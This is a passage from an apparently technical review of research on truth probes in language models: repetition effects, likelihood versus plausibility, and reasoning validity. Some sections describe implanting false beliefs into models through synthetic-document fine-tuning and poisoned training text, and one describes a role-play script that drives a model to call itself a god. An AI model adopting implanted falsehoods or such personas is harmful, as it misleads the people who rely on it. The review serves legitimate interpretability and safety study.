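| Truth | +0.977 | +1.012 | +0.097 | −0.041 (not significant) |
| Importance | +0.607 | +1.184 | −0.149 | +0.003 (not significant) |
| Sentiment | +0.699 | +0.380 | −0.322 | −0.080 |
| Interest | +0.083 | +0.534 | −0.107 | −0.256 |

Qwen had the largest rise in truth ratings, but its importance ratings rose even more, and it also rated repeated statements as more cheerful and more interesting. If a model rates repeated statements higher in general, a higher truth rating isn't evidence that it finds a statement truer. Psychologists call this general preference for familiar things the mere exposure effect. To show an illusory truth effect, truth ratings must rise by more than this general increase.

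By that standard, Bouleimen and colleagues found an illusory truth effect in Gemma and a small one in Llama, whose other ratings fell. The result for Gemma is less clear than it looks from the averages. For a statement that Gemma rated 4 when new, the predicted gains in truth and importance ratings were about the same: 0.87 and 0.88 at one sampling temperature, and 0.92 and 0.82 at another. The averages differ more because gains shrank as initial ratings rose, and they shrank more steeply for importance. Qwen's result is also unclear, because its gains ranged from 0.38 to 1.18 and could hide an effect specific to truth.

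Another weakness of the design is that the model's own comments and reshares stay in its context. A model that has shared a post approvingly might rate it as true to be consistent. In *Automatic or Controlled?*, Ren and Wang (2026) tested the effect of earlier answers on a different task, in which 15 models classified words as living or nonliving and each word appeared four times. In base models, which have only learned to predict text, repetition made the correct answer much more likely. When Ren and Wang removed the models' earlier answers but kept the repeated words, only about 15% of this effect remained.

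In instruct models, which are trained further to follow instructions, the effect was generally weaker and often faded as more words came between repetitions. In the largest Qwen instruct model, it reversed. Differences in this later training might help explain why the four models in the social media experiment behaved so differently, although the results here come from classifying words rather than judging truth.

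### Copies and independent sources

Rating a repeated statement as truer is a mistake only if the repetition carries no information. Suppose that one source gives a person's birth year as 1950 and another gives 1952, that one of them must be right, and that each source is right 80% of the time. Each date then has a probability of 50%. A second, independent source for 1950 multiplies the odds by four, which raises its probability to 80%. If the second report is instead a copy of the first source's report, the probability should stay at 50%.

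Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, compared these cases in 13 models. They gave the models tables about fictional people, places and organisations that disagreed on one detail, and measured the probability of each answer. The entities were invented, so the models had no stored knowledge to fall back on. With one table from each side, they tended to favour government sources over social media users. Schuster and colleagues then strengthened the social media side in three ways:

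- Naming a second user as a source for the same table changed the models' preference by an average of 6.2 percentage points.
- Showing the first user's table twice changed it by 30.0 points.
- Showing the table twice, with a different user named each time, changed it by 33.9 points.

A duplicate that added no evidence therefore had about five times the effect of a new witness. The models also kept much of this bias when the prompt told them that simple repetition should not influence their choice. This is strong evidence against the idea that they treat repetition only as testimony.

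Language models do take some account of who makes a claim. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), false claims swayed models far more often when the prompt attributed them to an apparently credible outside source than when it presented them as the user's own belief. The same model can evidently be sensitive to both a claim's source and its mere repetition.

A document that has made the same claim five times will probably make it again, so a model that favours the repeated claim may be predicting the document well. But repetition is a bad way to judge whether the claim is true, so the model will still mislead anyone who relies on it to check the claim.

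### Probe scores when the prompt changes

The experiments so far measured ratings and answer probabilities. The evidence on internal signals comes mostly from adding text other than repeated statements to the prompt. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) applied three probing methods to four models and found that the probes responded to relevant context, as they should, but that irrelevant context also had a sizeable effect on a sentence's score. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found that relevant context usually changed truth representations more than random context did, and that adding context generally pushed true and false statements further apart. Repeating a statement could therefore change a probe's score just by adding text, so a fair test would need a control prompt that repeats an unrelated sentence as often.

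A conversation can even reverse a truth signal. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic regression on the hidden states of Gemma 3 27B as it processed right and wrong answers to yes-or-no questions. In some of the training prompts, they told the model it was "opposite day" and that it should answer wrongly. They did this so that the regression would learn which answer was factual rather than which answer the model was expected to give.

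Lampinen and colleagues then gave the model a script in which an AI describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. By the end, wrong answers to questions about these topics scored higher than right ones, while scores for general science questions stayed roughly the same. When the model answered the questions itself, its accuracy fell from 78% to 0% on the chakra questions, but only from 99% to 95% on the general ones.

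Repetition is probably not the main cause. In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the scores swung depending on which side was speaking. Each side's claims accumulate as the argument goes on, so a signal driven by repetition should not keep reversing. Science fiction stories had a much weaker effect than conversations in which the model seemed to have made the claims itself. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the representations change to fit the role the model is playing.

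They also found little change in the 4B version of Gemma 3, whose truth ratings rose by almost a full point in the social media experiment. The two experiments used different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is consistent with the idea that repetition can change a model's ratings while leaving its truth signal mostly unchanged.

### False facts in training text

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) further trained four Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on texts about 52 facts. Some texts gave the correct answer and others gave a plausible wrong one, such as that the tiger is the fastest animal. The texts ranged in style from encyclopedia entries to forum posts. The full run had 12,000 steps of four texts each, or about 920 texts per fact if they were spread evenly.

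When 10% of the texts were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. This rose to 27–33% when half were false, and to more than 55% when at least 90% were. The models gave the false answer less than a third of the time even when half the texts were false, which suggests that their earlier knowledge still influenced their answers. The share of unclear answers stayed fairly steady, so the models mostly switched from one answer to another and did not become more uncertain.

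With only false texts, a visible shift came after about 1,000 steps, or roughly 77 texts per fact. The changes were often abrupt, and Churina and colleagues suggest that a false association stays latent until exposure reaches a threshold. A simpler explanation is possible. They compared the two answers using

$$\Delta LL = \log p(\text{correct answer}) - \log p(\text{false answer})$$

and counted a fact as flipped once this fell below zero. A lead that shrinks steadily will still change hands all at once. If many facts start with similar leads, they will also flip at around the same time.

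Churina and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the decoder head to hidden states from earlier layers, to see which answer those states favour. In the 3B model, the shift towards the false answer was concentrated in layers 25 to 36. Replacing a hidden state at the end of the prompt with the one from the original model restored the correct preference in up to 57% of cases. But Marks and Tegmark found that hidden states there already encode the answer, so restoring the original ones should often restore the original answer. None of these measurements is a truth probe, so they don't rule out that the model learned to answer "tiger" while an earlier layer still represented the statement as false.

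### Implanting plausible and implausible facts

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used truth probes. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents about a single false fact, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The synthetic documents included news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, all written as though the fact were true. The model usually began to give answers consistent with the false fact after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million words and word fragments.

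They repeated this for 24 false facts of varying plausibility. One plausible claim was that the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022. A subtler technical falsehood was that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane, and an egregious one was that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

The first probe was a logistic regression trained on 200 true and false answers to general knowledge questions unrelated to the implanted facts. Slocum and colleagues counted an implant as successful when the probe labelled the false claim true and the correct claim false. This happened at a high rate for most kinds of fact, though not for the most egregious ones, so the internal truth signal had usually changed along with the model's answers.

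A stricter test showed a clearer difference between plausible and implausible facts. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of these 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every topic. The probe still identified most implanted falsehoods as false. In the two most plausible categories, it missed all the falsehoods about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier but conceivable events.

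The probability that the original model assigned to the false version of a fact also predicted how well the implant would work, explaining about 60% of the variation on most measures. Training implanted the egregious facts less firmly. For example, a model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

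The strict probe's success does not prove that the model disbelieved the facts the probe flagged. Slocum and colleagues found that their synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the probe may have picked up traces of this. The training set included implanted true facts to keep the probe from relying on such cues, but this may not have fully worked.

Even a single prompt can change whether a truth probe labels a statement true. Slocum and colleagues also wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each false fact and kept the best. The standard probe then labelled most of the false facts true, without any further training, but the model often abandoned them when challenged. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, got a different result with Qwen3-8B. They translated its middle-layer activations into words and counted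 terms such as "false" and "incorrect". These words appeared often when the prompt contained a false fact, but not in a model trained on 10,000 documents about that fact. The prompt results could differ because of the size of the model, how persuasive the prompt was, or the measure, since an absence of words like "false" is not the same as a high truth score.

Sutradhar and Roger also trained a model on documents about roughly a thousand different facts, placing each document's fact in a special tag before it. Afterwards, when the tag contained a false fact the model had not been trained on, the model often acted on it, and words like "false" no longer surfaced. A model can therefore learn to accept a claim from a particular place in the prompt without seeing the claim repeatedly.

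Should a model trained on thousands of false documents have resisted them? If the documents were independent and honest, believing them would be reasonable, and a model has no direct way to know that one program wrote them all. A careful reader would also need more evidence for less plausible claims. If each document multiplies the odds of a claim by the same factor $c$, then after $n$ documents

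$$\log(\text{odds}) = \log(\text{prior odds}) + n \log c$$

A claim with prior odds of 1 to 9 needs 2.2 units of evidence to reach even odds, while one with odds of 1 to a million needs 13.8, which takes about six times as many documents. We would therefore expect plausible facts to take hold more strongly if models update sensibly, as well as if they are biased towards plausibility.

Other results fit the evidence account less well. Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to cite well-known institutions, fictional ones or none at all, and this made no difference to how well the model adopted the facts. They also used fewer different documents and repeated each one more often to keep the amount of training the same. For the more plausible facts, this worked about as well as using all 40,000 documents, although a reader gains no new evidence by rereading the same page. For one egregious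 fact, cutting the number of documents to 2,000 lowered the rate of answers that agreed with it from 80% to 50%. The comparison with a reader is imperfect because a model may learn only part of a document on the first pass.

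## Does a truth probe read more than how likely a text is?

Likelihood is the first explanation to rule out, because it can correlate closely with truth. Marks and Tegmark used fixed templates to build two sets of statements, one about which country a city is in and one about what Spanish words mean. The correlation between a statement's truth and the log-probability the largest Llama 2 model assigned to it was 0.85 for the city statements and 0.95 for the translations.

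These correlations give a rough idea of how well likelihood would do by itself. Suppose that half the statements are true, and that the log-probabilities of the true and false ones follow bell curves of equal width. A correlation of $r$ then gives

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{2}\,r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}\right)$$

which is 0.99 for the cities and almost exactly 1 for the translations. A near-perfect score on either set is therefore no evidence that a probe reads anything beyond likelihood.

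### Why a text predictor might represent truth

A model might still represent truth because doing so helps it predict text. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, note that reliable sources tend to share features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. They call the shared features of such a group a persona. A document that resembles these sources will probably stay accurate when it moves to a new subject, so a model that recognises the persona can predict the document better.

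They tested the idea by training Alpaca, an instruction-following model, on true answers to some TruthfulQA questions. On unrelated TruthfulQA questions, its share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%, while training on false answers lowered it to 10%. The training answers did not supply the facts needed for these questions, so the model had apparently learned which kind of source to imitate. It may also have learned to answer "no", which is often right on TruthfulQA. On a separate set of misconceptions, training on true answers raised the share from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error, but training on false answers lowered it to 31%.

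Joshi and colleagues then trained small networks from scratch on invented arithmetic. Each operator had two meanings, and they picked one at random to be the true one. If an operator's true meaning was addition and its false meaning was subtraction, combining 3 and 2 gave 5 in a true equation and 1 in a false one. Every equation began with a tag naming its source. In one version of the data, two sources used the true meaning at least 80% of the time for every operator, and two others used it at most 20% of the time. In another version, each source was reliable on a different set of operators, so no group of sources was generally reliable.

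A linear probe then used the hidden state at the equals sign to predict whether the network's answer would be true. When the data contained a reliable group, the probe did better on operators that were not in its training data. The network also then gave true answers for a reliable source on an operator that had never appeared with that source in training.

However, the unreliable sources in this experiment also agreed with one another, and swapping the labels on the "true" and "false" meanings would have left the training data much the same. The networks therefore learned which sources belong together, but nothing in the data marked one group as right. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the features behind a persona may be spurious.

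In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) studied a case without this symmetry, in which false answers are random. Each training example had a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute, such as Churchill's nationality, British, the capital of France, Paris. With probability $\rho$ both attributes were correct, and otherwise both were random. A correct first attribute was therefore a sign that the second would be correct too. If there are very many possible attributes, knowing which kind of example it is reading reduces the model's loss on the second attribute by

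$$H(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits. The saving is one bit when half the examples are true and only 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even at 99%, a one-layer network learned the distinction. It memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches, and at around 7,500 its hidden states for true and false examples abruptly became linearly separable.

In a simplified version of this network, the mechanism is easy to follow. The attention layer combines vectors for the subject $x$ and the attribute $y$. If its learned weights are equally strong for both, their contribution is proportional to

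$$\alpha\,(e_{g^{-1}(y)} - e_x) + \beta\,(u_{g(x)} - u_y)$$

Here $e_x$ is the input vector for the subject, $u_y$ is the output vector for the attribute, $g(x)$ is the attribute memorised for $x$, and $g^{-1}(y)$ is the subject that goes with $y$. Both brackets are zero for a true pair, while a false pair leaves a vector of squared length $2\alpha^2 + 2\beta^2$. The network then rescales the hidden state to a fixed length, so a leftover vector shrinks everything else in it. This makes true and false pairs linearly separable and the network less confident about the next attribute after a false pair.

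Ravfogel and colleagues found similar behaviour in Llama 3 8B. When a statement about which language someone speaks followed two false sentences, the model gave the correct answer less than a quarter of the probability it gave after true ones. Their evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. In a collection of news articles, two events from the same article were both labelled "certainly false" about twice as often as chance would predict. But that label means the event did not happen, so it also applies when an article accurately reports that a meeting did not take place.

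The theory explains how a truth signal could arise without labels, but it defines "true" as the attribute that most often appears with a subject in the training data, so a popular misconception would count as true. The mechanism also compares the attribute the network predicted with the one in the text, which is close to measuring surprise. A network that did only this would detect a mismatch between Paris and Australia in "Paris is not in Australia" and classify the true statement as false.

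### True statements that are unlikely

Negation can therefore show whether a probe reads more than likelihood. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most probable country is still France, which makes the sentence false. In the negated versions of their datasets, Marks and Tegmark found that truth correlated with log-probability at −0.63 for cities and −0.89 for translations. By the formula above, likelihood alone would have an AUROC of 0.13 on the negated cities and 0.003 on the negated translations. A comment on *how well do truth probes generalise*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that probes for the largest Llama 2 model often transfer well to these negated statements, which probes that read only likelihood could not do.

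Some probes did pick up a feature whose relation to truth reverses under negation. When Marks and Tegmark added negated city statements to the training data, transfer improved, mostly because the probes did better on negated translations. They suggest that the feature may be "close association", such as the link between Beijing and China, which is present whether or not the sentence contains "not". In the early layers of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the direction that separates true from false city statements is opposite for negated and non-negated statements. The two directions then become perpendicular and align in later layers, as though the network first represents the association and then computes whether the statement is true.

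Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on likelihood. They had a Llama model generate 10,000 passages that made no factual claims, and ended each with either the most probable token or the 100th most probable. Probes trained to tell these endings apart were good at separating true from false statements in the Spanish translations, where truth and likelihood nearly coincide, but did worse than chance on datasets where the two conflict. Together with the transfer to negated statements, this is strong evidence that the truth probes use more than likelihood, although a surprising final token is only one way for text to be improbable.

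Probes also transfer well between subjects, but negated statements are a better test. Probes trained on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", together with their "smaller than" counterparts, correctly classified over 95% of statements translating Spanish words in the two larger models. Number comparisons and Spanish vocabulary have little in common, so a probe could hardly succeed by recognising the topic. However, likelihood alone would also classify the translations very well.

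### Does the model use the direction?

A probe can find information that a network represents but never uses. To check for this, Marks and Tegmark gave a model two labelled translations and a third to label TRUE or FALSE. They then added the probe's direction to the hidden states over the end of the third statement. They scaled the direction so that, by the probe's measure, it would turn an average false statement into an average true one. Let $D$ be the average of $P(\text{TRUE}) - P(\text{FALSE})$. The effect of the change on false statements is

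$$E = \frac{D_{\text{false, changed}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}}$$

A value of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it did true ones. Subtracting the direction from true statements gives a similar measure in reverse. The table shows results for mass-mean probes.

| Training data | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
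|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negated cities | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Larger than | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| Larger than and smaller than | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely endings | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

A direction learned from statements about cities can therefore control how a model labels Spanish vocabulary. Logistic regression classified the translations about as accurately but found much less effective directions in the 13B model. When it was trained on city statements, its directions had effects of only 0.13 and 0.19. A probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether the model uses the direction the probe found.

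The last row makes these results harder to interpret. In the 70B model, the likelihood direction was better than the direction from city statements at making the model treat false statements as true, even though it was not derived from factual statements. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because truth and likelihood are closely correlated among the translations. The intervention is therefore good evidence that the directions influence the model's answers, but weak evidence that they represent truth rather than likelihood. Running the same experiment on negated statements would separate truth from likelihood much better.

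### Newer tests of transfer

Marks and Tegmark used only Llama 2 models, which are now several generations old. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as successful transfer, which is a lenient standard. Probes failed on all six topics in the smallest Llama 2 model, but succeeded on four in Llama 3.1 8B, five in the 70B version and all six in the 70B version trained to follow instructions. This is consistent with more capable models representing truth in a way that depends less on wording. Probes trained on a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with random weights scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on animal facts, compared with 1.0 for the real model, so the probes' success depended on what the model had learned in training.

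Bao and colleagues also applied a probe trained on simple statements to answers that Llama 3.1 8B had generated to trivia questions. About 55% of the answers were correct. The probe accepted 80% of all the answers, and 64% of those it accepted were correct. These figures imply that it accepted 93% of the correct answers and about 65% of the wrong ones. A model's own mistakes are often believable, unlike the statement that "silla", the Spanish for chair, means "neighbour". Near-perfect scores on template statements are therefore weak evidence of how well a probe will catch such mistakes.

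Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a probe at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. From layer 4, probes trained on city statements were almost perfect on other affirmative city statements. But in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated statements was close to zero, which means they scored false statements as more likely to be true than true ones. This reversal disappeared in the middle layers. Tracking likelihood or close association would explain the early failure but not the later success. Whether a probe reads one of these cues or something closer to truth may therefore depend on the layer.

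A probe that Poulis and colleagues trained on one-step sums, such as $37 + 15 = 52$, gives even better evidence against the likelihood explanation. At layer 25, its AUROC averaged 0.96 across affirmative city statements, negated ones and pairs joined by "and". Since AUROC can't exceed 1, its score on the negated statements must have been at least 0.86. Its training data contained no cities and no uses of the word "not". A probe that relied on likelihood should have scored well below 0.5 on the negated statements.

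However, transfer has clear limits. Poulis and colleagues also used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. A probe trained on these had an AUROC of 0.82 on new examples, but one trained on lists of two cities reached only 0.57. Probes trained on two-step sums stayed below 0.65 on three-step sums. Asking the model whether a statement was correct also changed the direction that a probe found, sometimes making it almost perpendicular to the original. These results are evidence against a single truth direction that works for every task and prompt, but they don't suggest that probes track likelihood instead.

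*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* goes further and reports that classifiers of right and wrong answers fail to transfer from one task to another. Part of the disagreement may come from what the classifiers judge, since answers that a model generates differ from statements that it reads. Another part may come from how researchers compare directions. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) point out that hidden states vary along only a small number of directions. Ordinary cosine similarity gives every dimension equal weight, including those along which the data barely change. They propose weighting the dimensions by the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test data:

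$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

This measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. Two directions can therefore look nearly unrelated by cosine similarity and still classify the same statements alike.

In Llama 3.3 70B, Ying and colleagues found that probes transferred well among definitions, empirical facts, logical claims, facts about fiction and ethical behaviour, but not to some kinds of lying. This broad transfer raises some doubt about whether the probes read factual truth. "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is not a fact about the world, and "I told the jury the correct information" is in the dataset because it describes good conduct. These statements may resemble ordinary facts in that a reliable writer would endorse them,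 which is closer to the persona account than to truth in the strict sense.

Ying and colleagues also shifted the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B along different truth directions. Directions specific to one domain usually made the model favour correct answers slightly more, while a direction that worked across all domains made it favour them slightly less. A general truth signal may be good for monitoring a model even if the model makes little use of it.

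### Unlikely text and implausible claims

Negated statements can help test whether a probe tracks truth or just how likely a text is, but they don't help distinguish truth from plausibility. "The city of Paris is not in Australia" is improbable as text because few people would write it, but the claim is both true and easy to believe.

| Statement | Truth | Likelihood | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
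| Paris is in France | True | High | High |
| Paris is in Australia | False | Low | Low |
| Paris is not in Australia | True | Low | High |
| Paris is not in France | False | High | Low |

The columns for truth and plausibility match in every row. A probe that measured only plausibility would transfer perfectly from affirmative to negated statements and would outperform any probe trained on likely and unlikely endings. The other datasets have much the same weakness, because Marks and Tegmark chose simple, uncontroversial statements and made the false ones by swapping in another country or a random English word. Their controls rule out raw likelihood as a full explanation, but a probe could pass all of them by measuring how believable a statement is.

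A truth probe can read plausibility, rather than just how likely a text is, only if models represent the two separately. *Is This Just Fantasy?* gives good evidence that they do. It compares events that are probable (chilling a drink with ice), improbable (with snow), impossible (with fire) and inconceivable (with "yesterday"). For every two categories, the paper pairs sentences that differ by a word or so and finds a direction with the mass-mean formula. It thus gets a plausibility direction from probable and improbable events by the same method that gives a truth direction from true and false statements.

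In models with at least 2 billion parameters, these directions classified events in new datasets at least as well as sentence probability did, and often much better. For example, probability tends to be higher for "The scientific research was funded by the microscope" than for the same sentence with "traveler", because the words "microscope" and "research" often appear together. The directions ranked such pairs correctly.

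The directions also predicted human judgements. The table shows the share of people who said an event was possible, alongside predictions from classifiers that used either the directions or the sentence's probability in Gemma 2 9B.

| Someone is about to… | People | From directions | From probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a road | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| clean a cloud | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| stay awake for 5 days | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
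| stay awake for 5 years | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

Probability gave almost the same prediction for all four events, while the directions followed people's judgements fairly closely. The direction from improbable to probable events also correlated strongly with how likely people rated each event.

Two other papers suggest that the gap between likelihood and plausibility depends on the sentences being tested. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (2024) compares closely matched sentences, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher." When the words are the same, differences in probability depend in large part on whether the event makes sense. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) found that linear probes could recover plausibility from hidden states, but the probes transferred only partly between events with one living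 participant and events with two. There may be several plausibility directions, just as there seem to be several truth directions.

*Is This Just Fantasy?* does not compare the directions for truth and plausibility, and its sentences could not show whether the two coincide. "Someone chilled a drink using snow" is improbable but has surely happened, while an ordinary event may never have taken place.

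The closest comparison comes from *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, which used false statements that people in a past era believed. The direction of a probe trained to separate these from falsehoods that people then also rejected was nearly at right angles to the truth probe's direction. This suggests that the probe for what people of a period would accept detects a different property from truth. But past belief is only one form of plausibility, and Ying and colleagues' results show that a right angle is weak evidence that two probes classify statements differently. Directions for distinct judgements can also overlap considerably, as *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) found for validity and plausibility.

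The answer may also depend on how much the model knows. If plausibility means how well a claim fits everything a model has learned, then claims about well-known facts are plausible when true and implausible when false, so no experiment on the location of Paris could separate truth from plausibility. The two differ when a particular fact contradicts a general expectation, as when someone who knows that Sydney is Australia's largest city wrongly assumes that it is also the capital.

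## Does the signal follow what the premises support or what sounds believable?

Researchers can separate truth from plausibility more cleanly by putting the relevant facts in the prompt. The same conclusion can then follow from one set of premises but not from another, so a signal that tracks whether it follows must use the premises. If the signal hardly changes when researchers remove them, it depends mainly on the conclusion itself.

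### Valid arguments and believable conclusions

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. A valid argument can have false premises, as in "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; therefore some dogs are cats." The conclusion is absurd, but it follows from the premises as long as canines exist. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Valentino, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an invalid argument with a believable conclusion: "All students read; some readers are professors; therefore some students are professors." The conclusion doesn't follow because the readers who are professors might not include any students.

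People and language models often accept invalid arguments that have believable conclusions. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* tested ten models on 1,280 such arguments. The table shows how often one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B, judged an argument valid.

| Argument | Conclusion | Answering at once | After step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Plausible | 100% | 99% |
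| Valid | Implausible | 61% | 93% |
| Invalid | Plausible | 33% | 13% |
| Invalid | Implausible | 2% | 0% |

If $R$ is the share of arguments the model judges valid, the average effect of a plausible conclusion is

$$CE = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[(R_{\text{valid, plausible}} - R_{\text{valid, implausible}}) + (R_{\text{invalid, plausible}} - R_{\text{invalid, implausible}})\Big]$$

The paper calls this the content effect. It is 0 for a model that ignores plausibility and 1 for one that relies on it alone. For Qwen2.5-32B it was 0.35 when the model answered immediately. The same calculation for validity gives 0.63, so the model's answers depended on logic almost twice as much as on plausibility. Across the ten models, the content effect ranged from 0.06 to 0.42 for immediate answers and from about 0 to 0.15 after reasoning.

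### Do validity and truth share a direction?

To look for the cause, the same paper applied the mass-mean formula to the hidden state just before the model's answer. This gave one direction from arguments the model called invalid to those it called valid, and another from statements it called false to those it called true. (The paper counts a statement as plausible if it is actually true, so its plausibility direction is close to what other researchers call a truth direction.)

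In the two main models, the cosine similarity of the two directions was between 0.48 and 0.64, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. The validity direction's similarity to the directions for two unrelated judgements was between −0.17 and 0.13. Those judgements were whether a request is harmless and whether one term is broader than another.

Steering also worked across tasks. Adding the truth direction could make a model call an invalid argument valid, and adding the validity direction could make it call a false statement true. Nine of the ten models had at least one layer where a direction from one task flipped more than three quarters of the answers in the other.

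The models' biased verdicts, which were used as labels, can't be the main reason the two directions are similar. Step-by-step reasoning made the verdicts much less biased, yet the directions stayed about equally similar. The biased labels could still explain some of the similarity. If the four kinds of argument were equally common, 68% of those that Qwen2.5-32B called valid would have plausible conclusions, compared with 33% of those it called invalid. The mass-mean formula would put this difference into the validity direction even if the network represented validity and truth separately.

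A better explanation may be that "valid" and "true" both express approval of a claim. The hidden state just before an answer encodes the coming answer, so both directions could include a general signal that a claim is right. The two comparison tasks wouldn't reveal this, because neither involves judging whether a claim is right. The overlap is therefore good evidence that the two judgements share something late in the network, but weaker evidence that a probe applied at the end of a plain statement mixes validity with truth.

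The paper also tested whether adding the average difference between hidden states in the validity task and those in the truth task would remove the bias. In Qwen2.5-32B, the content effect fell from 0.35 to 0.07, but overall accuracy stayed at about 82%, so accuracy on arguments where validity and plausibility agree must have fallen from 99% to about 86%. In Qwen3-14B, overall accuracy rose from 87% to 97%.

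Valentino and colleagues used a different vector, the difference between hidden states that led to correct answers and those that led to biased ones. Using it in Llama 3.1 8B halved the content effect and raised accuracy from 78% to 85%. This is more evidence that the network had usable information about validity that its answers did not fully reflect. The method did not help two of the eight models when they answered without worked examples.

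### Right answers reached by bad reasoning

A newer experiment replaces the believable conclusion with a correct one. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, took correct solutions to maths problems and damaged the reasoning but kept the final answer. They shuffled the steps, deleted an essential one, removed a fact from the question or substituted a circular argument. Nine reasoning models then graded the results. The best, Claude Fable 5, marked 83% of the damaged solutions as flawed, and GPT-5 marked 52%. Every model could solve at least 94% of the problems. People solved 81% of an easier set and found the flaw in 75% of its damaged solutions.

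Sun and colleagues also trained a probe on GPT-oss-20B to tell sound solutions from damaged ones. It was 89% accurate on solutions the model had graded correctly, but below 50% on damaged solutions the model had accepted. They conclude that a correct answer can corrupt the model's representation of bad reasoning. However, the model had accepted every sound solution in the training data and rejected every damaged one. The probe could therefore have learned to predict the model's verdict, and it would then fail whenever that verdict was wrong. A second probe, whose training data included accepted damaged solutions, still did little better than chance on them, which is stronger evidence that the hidden states lacked a clear signal of the flaw.

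They then replaced the hidden states over the correct answer with those from a copy of the solution whose answer was one too high. This changed the verdict from valid to invalid in 56% of cases in GPT-oss-20B and 52–86% in three Qwen3 models. A wrong answer is a good reason to reject a solution, but the steps were just as bad before the change, so the models had evidently accepted many of these solutions because the answer was right.

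### Changing the premises

*Truth-value judgment in language models* kept the conclusion fixed and varied the text before it. One dataset used school science questions, such as whether New York has its shortest period of daylight in December or June. One version of the prompt first listed relevant facts, for example that New York is in the northern hemisphere, and labelled each one "correct". Other versions labelled the facts "incorrect", swapped them for unrelated facts, turned them into random letters or left them out. A second dataset paired descriptions of pictures, such as "Four children are playing in some water" with "The children are wet".

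A consistent signal should rise after a supporting premise, fall after a contradicting one, and stay the same after an unrelated fact or gibberish. If the prompt labels a supporting premise as incorrect, a model could reasonably either accept the label and stop counting the premise as support, or rely on its own knowledge and ignore the label. The table gives the average scores of logistic-regression probes on the smallest Llama 2 model.

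| Data and training | Supported, premise "correct" | Supported, premise "incorrect" | No premise | Contradicted, premise "incorrect" | Contradicted, premise "correct" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, trained without premises | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Science, trained with premises | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Pictures, trained without premises | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
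| Pictures, trained with premises | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

On the science questions, the scores moved in the direction the premises supported, even when the probe was trained without premises. Labelling the premises incorrect removed most of their effect, so the signal mostly followed the prompt.

In the third row, supported conclusions scored slightly higher when the prompt called the description incorrect than when it called it correct. Neither reasonable response would produce this. The paper links it to a known flaw in the picture dataset, where one can often guess from the second sentence alone whether it fits the description. A probe that picks up such clues will give the sentence a high score whatever the premise.

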